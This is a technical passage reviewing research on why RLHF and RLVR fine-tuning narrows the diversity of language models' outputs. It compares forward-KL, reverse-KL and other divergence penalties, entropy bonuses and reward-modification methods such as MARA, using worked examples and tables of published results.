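Here Λ is the multiplier. It must exceed the highest reward, because otherwise some probabilities would be negative or infinite. Raising Λ lowers every probability, so exactly one value makes them sum to 1, and in general we must find it numerically. Multiplying both sides by $\Lambda - r(y)$ and summing over answers shows that Λ equals the target's average reward plus β. Since Λ exceeds the highest reward, the target's average reward is within β of the maximum.

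The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.

| β | Λ | Target with forward-KL penalty | Target with reverse-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.861 | 0.58, 0.31, 0.11 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.063 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.002 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

Both targets narrow as β falls, but the forward-KL target narrows more slowly. An answer's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap divided by β under a reverse-KL penalty, but only roughly in proportion to β divided by the gap under a forward-KL penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better answer is about 200 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL target and more than $10^{43}$ times as likely under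 the reverse-KL target. When two answers have equal rewards, both targets keep the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model.

The forward KL's apparent advantage reverses when we compare the targets at the same average reward. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL target has an average reward of 0.963 and an entropy of 0.57. The reverse-KL target reaches the same average reward at β = 0.28, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and an entropy of 0.65. The forward-KL target is less diverse because it gives the bad answer more probability and makes up the lost reward by putting more on the best answer and less on the second best.

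If the reference model is uniform, the reverse-KL target has the highest entropy possible for its average reward, since minimising the reverse KL from a uniform distribution is the same as maximising entropy. With other reference models, either penalty can give the target with higher entropy at the same average reward.

A policy can also collapse onto one output while its forward KL stays small. If a policy gives one fixed output 99% of the time and otherwise samples from the reference model, its forward KL is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, however unlikely that output is under the reference model. If the reference model gives the output a probability of $e^{-300}$, the reverse KL is about 297 nats. A forward-KL penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from collapsing onto an output that exploits an error in the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, in the limiting case,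 the forward-KL target can put probability on high-reward outputs that the reference model never produces.

### Why the gradient is not a forward-KL gradient

The gradient of the forward-KL-penalised objective is

$$\nabla J_{fwd} = \sum_y \left[\pi(y)\, r(y) + \beta\, \pi_{ref}(y)\right] \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Minimising a forward KL to a fixed distribution $h$ would instead follow $\sum_y h(y) \nabla \log \pi(y)$, which is ordinary next-token training on samples from $h$. For the two gradients to agree, $h$ would have to be proportional to the bracket, up to an added multiple of π, which doesn't change the gradient. But the bracket depends on the policy, so it changes with every update. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $h$ can make the gradients agree for arbitrary rewards.

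Only the penalty term in this gradient behaves like a forward KL. The reward term is still an average over the policy's own samples and gives larger updates to answers that are already more probable. Training with a forward-KL penalty can therefore lose good answers in much the same way as training with a reverse-KL penalty.

### Different penalties in DPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to other f-divergence penalties. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio $u = \pi/\pi_{ref}$ over the reference model's outputs. For many choices of $f$, the reward implied by a policy is $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant, which cancels when DPO compares two answers. This reward is $\beta \log u$ for the reverse KL and $-\beta/u$ for the forward KL. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, it is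 $\beta \log(2u/(1+u))$. The α-divergences lie between the two directions of KL, with α = 0 for the reverse KL and α = 1 for the forward KL in this paper's notation.

They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy in the table below is presumably the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer first, so chance would be 50%. Self-BLEU measures word overlap between responses, so a lower score means more diversity. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. The last column is a calculation from the loss, not one of their results. It shows how many times less likely the rejected answer must become for the model to fit a pair with 95% confidence at β = 0.1, if the chosen answer's probability stays the same.

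| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Required fall in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 | 1 × 10¹³ |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 | 2,000 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 | 250 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 | 80 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 | 30 |

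Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the reverse KL gives the best alignment and the least diversity. But the runs are poorly matched. The forward-KL model's accuracy is only four points above chance, so it had learned little from the preference data.

The last column suggests why. With a reverse-KL penalty, the loss gets close to its minimum only after the odds have changed by a factor of trillions. With a forward-KL penalty, it gets close once the rejected answer is 30 times less likely, which takes a small shift in the probability of each token. The same β therefore allows very different amounts of training. Jensen-Shannon requires about as much change as the reverse KL and gives almost the same accuracy and diversity.

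The α = 0.5 model is both more accurate and more diverse than the α = 0.3 model on every measure in the table, which doesn't fit a pure trade-off between accuracy and diversity. This could be noise, since the table has one value per setting and no error bars. A better test would tune β separately for each divergence until all the models reached the same accuracy, and then compare their diversity.

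In a smaller experiment on film reviews, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive text. The reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, the forward KL the highest, and Jensen-Shannon fell between them. They also tried PPO with each penalty. Subtracting a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range, which made it hard to learn a baseline for them. Training worked better when the penalty was added to the loss instead.

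A Jensen-Shannon penalty does not always give a wider target either. In their scaling, the three-answer example at β = 0.1 has a target of 0.91, 0.09 and 0.00, which is narrower than the target under either KL penalty. Near the reference model, this penalty is half as strong as a KL penalty with the same β.

They also tested calibration, treating the choice between the chosen and rejected answers as a two-way prediction. Calibration error rose during training, but it rose less with larger values of β (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9). They prove that the fine-tuned model's calibration error can exceed the original model's by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, averaged over prompts, but they don't claim that one divergence calibrates better than another. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 nats. RLHF policies commonly move by several nats, so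 the bound doesn't limit their calibration error.

### Different penalties in RLVR

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the reverse-KL penalty is a primary cause of lost diversity in RLVR. It proposes DPH-RL, which replaces that penalty with a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. In tests on mathematics and writing database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL beat GRPO both at the first attempt and over many attempts. These results are for RLVR and do not measure RLHF.

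If first-attempt accuracy rose as well, less optimisation alone can't explain the better coverage. This makes the result more persuasive than the DPO table, although pass@k measures only how many problems are solved.

Switching to a forward KL changes the training data as well as the direction of the penalty, because minimising a forward KL means training on text that the reference model wrote. *The Choice of Divergence* describes this penalty as a rehearsal mechanism. Rehearsal may explain much of the gain, since Huang and colleagues' remedy also relied on solutions from the reference model but used no KL penalty.

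Testing this would take one more run, with the forward-KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. The usual GRPO code nearly does this already, because its penalty is labelled a reverse KL but has the gradient of the forward KL. If the GRPO baseline used that code, both methods in the comparison had a forward-KL gradient and differed mainly in where the samples came from.

### Minimising different divergences to one target

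A cleaner test of mode-seeking keeps the target fixed and changes only the divergence. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called f-DPG. Training samples outputs from the policy $\pi$ and raises or lowers the probability of each according to a pseudo-reward, $-f'(\pi(y)/p(y))$, where $p$ is the target. Changing $f$, which defines the divergence, changes the pseudo-reward but not the target.

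Suppose the target assigns three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, while the policy assigns them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The policy produces the first answer too often, the second too rarely, and the third, which is a bad answer, far too often.

| Divergence | Overproduced answer | Neglected answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.59 | +2.30 | −6.21 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.25 | +1.70 | −0.69 |
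| Forward KL | −0.44 | +9.00 | −1.00 |

The forward KL rewards the neglected answer heavily, but its penalty for any output is at most 1, so it penalises the bad answer only slightly more than the overproduced good one. The reverse KL penalises the bad answer heavily but rewards the neglected one less. All three divergences still raise the neglected answer and are zero only when the policy matches the target. "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" divergences therefore differ in which errors training corrects first, and in which errors remain if it can't correct them all.

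Go and colleagues found that no divergence was best for everything. Each gave a different balance between alignment and diversity, and the differences persisted in larger models. Jensen-Shannon struck a good balance and often beat the forward KL by a wide margin. These results support the view that the choice of divergence matters in practice, but give less support to the idea that the forward KL is the natural fix.

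The result also shows that at least some of the policies had not matched their target, because policies that match the same target are identical whatever divergence they minimised. A shared target is not enough to make the runs comparable, since one policy may be more diverse than another because it has moved less far towards the target.

### Theorem proving with a fixed target

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, although it used RLVR rather than RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The target distribution was the starting model restricted to correct proofs, with their relative probabilities unchanged, and they trained the prover by minimising α-divergences to it. In their notation, α = 0 is the forward KL and α = 1 is the reverse KL, the opposite of the convention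 in the DPO table.

On 200 held-out problems, they plotted success at the first attempt (precision) against success in at least one of 256 attempts (coverage). This plot addresses the matching problem well because it allows coverage to be compared between methods with similar precision. The model at α = 0.25 had the best coverage and still improved on the starting model's precision. Models at α = 0.995 and above were as precise as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and typically had better coverage, though not as good as the α = 0.25 model's. Models with better coverage and worse precision tended to use a wider range of lemmas in their proofs.

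Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, rather than the target, causes the loss of diversity. But the reverse-KL end of their scale is unusual because the target gives wrong proofs a probability of exactly zero. The reverse KL to it is therefore infinite for any policy that can produce a wrong proof, so they had to stop just short of α = 1.

At α = 0.999, the pseudo-reward depends on the ratio $p/\pi$ raised to the power 0.001. A correct proof that is 100 times too rare then gets a factor of 1.005, while one that is twice too common gets 0.999. Because these factors are nearly equal, the update is close to reward maximisation with no penalty, as Kruszewski and colleagues derive. Nothing effectively keeps the correct proofs in proportion, so which ones survive depends on the training path. The low diversity at this end of the scale is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, where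 a penalty does pull the ratios back.

A better comparison comes from one of the paper's baselines, GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this baseline's target is almost the same as the paper's own. Even on a theorem that the starting model proves in 1% of attempts, a model that matched the β = 0.1 target would succeed about 99.6% of the time. The α = 0.25 model did better than this baseline over any number of attempts. This is the strongest evidence here that the divergence can matter when the target stays nearly fixed.

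In the same baseline, the reverse-KL penalty protected coverage. Only three problems became unsolvable with α = 0.25, and only three with GRPO at β = 0.1, whereas many more did with GRPO without a penalty. On one problem, the unpenalised model wrote 16 identical proofs.

A model that reached the target would prove every solvable theorem at the first attempt, so the trade-off in the results shows that none of these models reached it. The advantage of α = 0.25 could therefore come from a better training path, or from a better compromise for a model that can't represent the target. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They suggest starting at a low α and raising it during training, but leave this experiment for later work. If the final model kept its extra diversity, the training path would be responsible, but if it ended up like a model trained at high α throughout, the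 difference would lie in the optimum.

### Matching a distribution within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, a method meant to bring forward-KL training to ordinary RLVR. For each prompt, the policy generates eight outputs. DMPO gives each output a target share proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where α is now a temperature, and computes the policy's share from the output's average log-probability per token. It then adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

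The researchers tested DMPO and GRPO on optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and scored each solution against one from a standard algorithm. DMPO raised the average score from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. It also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%.

These gains in quality don't show that the model gives more varied answers. The paper infers collapse when a model finds valid but poor solutions, which could equally mean that the model is bad at optimising. In its discussion of training dynamics, the paper reports that DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO and calls this "structured diversity". Counting distinct valid solutions per problem would have shown whether the answers were more varied.

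DMPO is also only loosely connected to the forward KL. Its loss is a squared difference, which is the same in both directions, so it can't favour mode-covering over mode-seeking. DMPO assigns target shares only to the eight outputs that the policy sampled, so it can't restore an answer that the policy has stopped producing.

Using per-token averages also makes the matched distribution much sharper than the target. Suppose two 400-token outputs differ in reward by 0.1 and the temperature is 1, in the middle of the range that worked best. To match the target shares, their average log-probabilities must also differ by 0.1 per token, which makes one output $e^{40}$ times as likely as the other. For outputs of this length, the matched distribution is as sharp as an RLHF target with β = 0.0025. This may help explain the low entropy, and it undercuts the paper's claim that the policy would sample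 outputs in proportion to $\exp(r/\alpha)$.

The paper's account of why GRPO collapses has a similar weakness. It treats GRPO as the limit in which the weight on entropy goes to zero, where the target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward output. Minimising the forward KL to that target would give the same single output. The argument is therefore about reward sharpness, although the paper presents it as one about the direction of the KL.

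### When the model cannot represent the target

If a model cannot represent its target, the direction of the KL can affect the optimum. Dymetman argues that this is usually true of language models, so he expects a small β to favour narrow policies.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which holds for 9 of the 27. The base model is unrestricted and produces valid sequences 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It generates the last token without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the base model's distribution over valid sequences. He computed the gradient exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results.

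| β | Most likely sequences after training | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over many others | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% | 0.04 |

The base model restricted to valid sequences has an entropy of about 2.0, so the trained policy loses nearly all of the diversity it could have kept. Dymetman compares the trained policy with the bigram model that has the lowest forward KL from the restricted distribution. This bigram model stays much closer to that distribution, but only 39% of its sequences are valid, barely more than the base model's share. It is diverse largely because it produces so many invalid sequences, and few developers would accept it as a solution.

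The bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse. It limits a fully valid policy to at most three of the nine valid sequences, because each middle token has to determine the last one, but it doesn't force the further drop from three to one. The bigram family includes a policy that always starts and ends with 0 and varies the middle token, and this policy is valid every time. If it divides its probability between 000, 010 and 020 in the base model's proportions, it has a lower KL from the base model than a policy that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. The final collapse onto 000 is therefore not the best solution available to the bigram model under a reverse KL, and must come from the path of training.

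Dymetman reports further evidence for this. An unrestricted model, which could match the target exactly, still collapsed when he trained it at small β. The push towards valid outputs early in training narrowed its policy before it could get near the target. Starting instead from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The problem in this case was the order of training rather than a limit on what the model could represent.

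### Are large language models in this situation?

In the strict sense they almost certainly are. To match an RLHF target exactly, a model must choose each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{V(y_{\leq t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways in which the reference model might continue the text so far. The model would have to know, after every token, how well each possible continuation is likely to turn out. For a hard proof this can amount to solving the problem before writing it down. Dymetman cites results showing that for some simple checkers, no standard autoregressive model can represent the restricted distribution.

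However, a policy that matches its target inexactly need not be narrow. Whether it is narrow depends on whether the model can represent a varied policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best narrow one. This may be impossible for a difficult theorem, if the model can memorise one proof reliably but makes errors whenever it tries others. The model usually can represent such a policy for jokes, opinions and short stories. Language models already write many acceptable jokes when a user asks for a list, and varying a single answer takes little more than spreading probability across several choices for an early token.

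In an extreme case, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". The model could easily represent a mixture of the two answers, yet nearly every run settled on one, which fits poorly with limited capacity as the main cause of lost diversity. Go and colleagues found that the differences between divergences persisted in larger models. Larger models can represent more distributions, so the differences should have shrunk if capacity were responsible. Their result is only suggestive, since the larger models may still have fallen well short of the target.

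Developers could test a particular model by drawing many samples from the reference model, reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and fine-tuning a copy on the result with the ordinary next-token loss. This minimises the forward KL to the RLHF target, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on filtered high-reward samples already approximates it. At moderate values of β, the weights don't fall on just a handful of samples. If the copy then earned about the same reward as the RLHF policy with much more diversity, the model would be able to represent a varied solution, and the RLHF policy's narrowness would have to come from the training path. If the copy stayed diverse but earned much less reward, that would be the first good evidence from a real RLHF target for the mode-seeking explanation.

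## Entropy bonuses and rewards changed to favour diversity

Researchers can also keep the reverse KL and change the target distribution, by adding an entropy bonus or altering the rewards. If the direction of the KL were the main cause of lost diversity, a policy trained this way would stay narrow even with a broad target.

### What an entropy bonus does to the target

With a bonus of η per nat of entropy, the objective for one prompt is

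$$J_\eta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(y)\right) - (\beta + \eta) \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The bonus raises the weight on the policy's entropy from β to β + η and leaves the pull towards likely text at β. Maximising with a Lagrange multiplier, as for the ordinary RLHF target, gives

$$\pi^*_\eta(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(y)}{\beta + \eta}\right) = \pi_{ref}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta + \eta}\right)$$

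GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same formula and show that maximising this objective still means minimising a reverse KL, now to the new target.

The entropy bonus softens the reward and also flattens the reference model's distribution by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. Flattening raises the probability of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, but it does so just as much for bad text, and there is far more bad text.

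In the earlier example, answers A and B have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Suppose that the remaining 0.2 belongs to a million poor texts instead of one, all equally likely and all with a reward of 0. At β = 0.1 the targets are:

| η | A | B | All poor texts together | B's share of the good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.0015% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 20% |
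| 0.05 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 8% | 74% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99% | 38% |

The balance between A and B improves slowly, while the share of poor text rises from 5% to 74% when η doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Raising β to 0.2 without any bonus also gives B 27% of the good answers, but only 0.2% of the output is poor text, because the reference model keeps its full weight.

With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the target distribution is proportional to $\exp(r/\eta)$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that small reward gaps can reduce diversity as much in this case as they can under the KL penalty.

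### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), splits the KL penalty into an entropy term with weight α and a term for the reference model's log-probabilities with weight β. This α equals β + η in the notation above. Ordinary RLHF and DPO have α = β. When α is larger than β, the target is the ordinary target raised to the power β/α and renormalised, so α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole responses.

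Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which they say makes the model overweight majority preferences. But the overweighting comes from dividing the reward by a small β, and the entropy term in the KL penalty counteracts it. SPL strengthens that term, so its success would support the reward-sharpness explanation better than theirs.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a DPO-style loss:

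$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The experiment therefore tests preference tuning without a separate reward model. It used a β of 0.1, values of α/β from 1 to 11, and 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The baseline was ordinary DPO sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. Three measures of diversity (embedding distance, and a language model's ratings of disagreement and of varied content) were each plotted against three measures of quality (win rate on a chatbot benchmark, average reward, and likelihood under the reference model). SPL gave a better trade-off than temperature sampling in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

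Ordinary temperature sampling flattens each next-token distribution separately, so every token adds another chance of an error that derails the text. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but contained many non-words. SPL at α/β = 2 produced similarly varied stories that were much less garbled.

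Slocum and colleagues explain the difference by noting that SPL's target preserves the ranking of whole responses, so the best individual responses remain the most likely. But this doesn't guarantee good samples. In the table above, A is still by far the most likely single response at η = 0.1, yet three quarters of the samples are poor.

That row corresponds to α/β = 2, where the trained SPL models mostly wrote coherent text. Slocum and colleagues never saw predominantly nonsensical output, even at much higher ratios, probably because the loss compares only responses in the dataset. Random strings don't appear in any pair, so nothing directly raises their probability, and the trained model probably remains far from its theoretical target.

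A larger α also means the policy has to move less. If the reference model gives both responses in a pair equal probability, the policy's log-odds must reach about 29 to fit the pair with 95% confidence at α = 0.1, but only about 15 at α = 0.2. Some of the extra diversity could come from this smaller movement. An ordinary DPO run at β = 0.2 would control for this, but all the runs used β = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether diversity helps a model solve mathematics problems when it has many attempts. The table gives the share of problems that a Mistral-7B model solved at least once in 128 attempts, after they tuned it on a broader preference dataset.

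| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | DPO, temperature 1.2 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 21.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 63.9% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 46.9% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Ordinary DPO did best on the medium problems, so extra diversity helped only where the model's usual approach tended to fail. The best α/β differed between the two hard sets, and SPL's gains over sampling at temperature 1.1 were modest. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on the hard MATH problems. Much of SPL's advantage over plain temperature sampling may therefore come from excluding unlikely tokens.

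### Entropy bonuses during reinforcement learning

In the closest test under RLHF, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They used a learned reward to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They divided the bonus by the length of the summary, because a model can otherwise raise its entropy just by writing more.

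Every model over-optimised the reward at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ let the 1-billion-parameter model train stably and improve on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at half that rate. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at $10^{-7}$, so the results show no simple trend with size, though each configuration had only one seed.

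Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in those that over-optimised. Çağatan and Akgün treat this as a correlation, but it would be expected if the models were drifting into text to which the reference model would have given very low probability. The experiment measured quality with greedy decoding, so it gives little information about useful diversity. It does show that entropy cannot replace the reference model as a measure of which text is plausible.

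RLVR experiments also show how an entropy bonus behaves in language-model training, though they don't measure its effect in RLHF. Strong bonuses can cause severe failures. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote coherent solutions before training and largely meaningless strings afterwards, with high entropy at nearly every token. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), a bonus weight of 0.1 caused a sudden drop in accuracy and a sharp increase in output length, although smaller increases in the weight had improved accuracy on the harder of two datasets.

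The right weight also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compares two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy weight. Entropy fell on mathematics problems despite the bonus, but rose uncontrollably on a mixture of mathematics and code. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit worked better in both cases.

Longer outputs make the problem worse. *TRE* (2026) reports that entropy bonus weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped on Countdown, a number puzzle, when answers were limited to 32 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, even the smaller weight no longer helped. The paper attributes this to the bonus shifting probability to the many invalid tokens, any one of which can ruin the rest of the answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, about 3% of 32-token answers and 40% of 512-token answers contain an invalid token.

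An entropy bonus can make random text score higher than correct answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a uniformly random policy has 11.9 nats of entropy per token. If the bonus adds up over tokens, a weight of 0.001 adds 0.38 to the score of a random 32-token answer and 6.1 to that of a random 512-token one. A correct answer earns only 1, so at 512 tokens the random policy outscores one that is always right. Real training may never reach such a policy, but a weight that is safe for short answers can still be dangerous for long ones.

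A fixed weight is also hard to set because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, gives the example of a weight that balances this pressure at step 50 but is too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* examines one remedy, which is to apply the bonus only when entropy falls below a set level. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) adjusts the weight automatically and computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens, so that the model earns no bonus from unlikely ones.

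These methods make training more stable, but they don't ensure that the extra entropy is useful. A model can have high entropy and still write about the same thing every time, as the earlier example of topics and synonyms showed. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that the role of entropy regularisation is less clear in language models than in classical reinforcement learning.

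### Changing the target with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target more selectively. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), modifies the rewards in each batch before an ordinary training step:

1. Sample outputs from the policy, score them, and choose a threshold τ. Outputs that score at least τ count as good.
2. Among the good outputs, find the one that is most likely under the reference model. This is the anchor, $z$.
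3. Replace the reward of each good output $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{ref}(z) - \log \pi_{ref}(y)\right)$.
4. Leave the other rewards as they are and update the policy as usual.

The third step gives every good output the anchor's reward, plus an amount that compensates for being rarer than the anchor under the reference model. Putting the new reward $\bar{r}$ into the formula for the RLHF target gives, for any good output,

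$$\pi_{ref}(y) \exp\left(\frac{\bar{r}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{ref}(z) \exp\left(\frac{r(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so all good outputs are equally likely under the new target. In the example with A and B, a threshold of 0.8 makes A the anchor and raises B's reward from 0.9 to 1.051. At β = 0.1, the target probabilities of A and B change from 82% and 18% to an even split, and the million poor texts have a combined probability of about 0.001%.

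MARA is closely related to an entropy bonus. For a good output, the new reward minus the usual penalty is

$$\bar{r}(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} = r(z) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(z) - \beta \log \pi(y)$$

The first two terms are the same for every good output, and the last favours outputs that the policy rarely gives. MARA therefore rewards entropy only among good outputs and keeps the reference model's full protection against poor text. However, it ignores quality differences above the threshold, so a response that barely qualifies should become as common as the best one.

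MARA is a useful test because it can change the target while keeping the reverse KL, β and the training algorithm the same. If minimising a reverse KL made a policy settle on one peak whatever the target, MARA would fail too.

#### The "1 or 2" task

In the task where a model must answer "1" or "2", nearly all unmodified runs settled on one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers with nearly equal probability and still learned the required format. Across checkpoints, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and produced more varied answers, whether the penalty used forward or reverse KL. The task is RLVR with a very simple checker, but the result shows that a language model trained with a reverse-KL penalty can learn a distribution with two peaks.

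The improvement with MARA doesn't show that the old target caused the collapse, because some of the unmodified runs had apparently gone past that target. MARA also gives the rarer number a slightly higher reward from the first training step, which counteracts the drift towards whichever answer is already more likely. The improvement could therefore come from the new target, the different path during training, or both.

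Researchers could test whether the target causes the collapse by first fine-tuning the model to give each number half the time, then using that model as the reference. Both numbers would then have the same reference probability, so MARA would leave the rewards unchanged and the ordinary target would already be an even split. If the model still collapsed under ordinary training, the target could not be the cause.

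#### Creative questions with a learned reward

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA in their Qwen3-1.7B experiment with a learned reward, which is much closer to RLHF. They used 10,000 prompts with five samples each and a Skywork reward model, and set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards. They then sampled ten answers to each question in a separate creative set. They estimated how many of the ten were distinct with a classifier-based metric, and scored their quality with a second reward model.

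| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding-based diversity | Lexical diversity | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 0.413 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 0.497 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 0.514 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 0.543 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 0.568 | 1.60 |

Ordinary training lowered the counts of distinct answers by less than their standard errors of about 0.25, so by this measure there was hardly any collapse for MARA to repair. The reverse-KL version gave 0.26 more distinct answers than RLOO, a difference of about one standard error. The forward-KL version gave 0.74 more than RLOO and also had the highest quality score.

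However, MARA's exact derivation applies only to the reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty, MARA's rewards can favour rare answers too strongly. Suppose A and B are the only good answers. Both have an original reward of 1, but their reference probabilities are 0.5 and 0.005. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL target gives B about 86% of the probability. The forward-KL version's better result is therefore hard to attribute to a target that spreads probability evenly across good answers.

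MARA did not restore the embedding-based diversity lost in ordinary training. One reason may be that it treats each text as a separate outcome. If one good joke has a thousand wordings and another has ten, a target that makes all good texts equally likely produces the first joke a hundred times as often as the second. This would fit the rise in lexical diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a model that designs molecules. In one task, MARA raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally dissimilar groups fell from 67 to 59.

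The small number of samples may also have limited the method. If only one of the five responses to a prompt clears the threshold, it serves as its own anchor and its reward doesn't change.

### Rewarding diversity directly

Other methods reward outputs for differing from each other. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality reward by a score based on how many of the other samples differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier identifies which responses mean the same thing.

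Their baseline lost much more diversity than the Qwen3 experiment did. They too trained on 10,000 chatbot prompts with a learned reward model, and GRPO cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the number fell only from 2.95 to 2.31. The base model, the reward model and the number of samples all differed from GX-Chen and colleagues' setup, so it is unclear why the loss was larger. The 8-billion-parameter setup would be a much better place to test MARA, because GRPO substantially reduces diversity there. In that setup, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers to 5.49, and its win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark was 55.2%, against 48.7% for GRPO.

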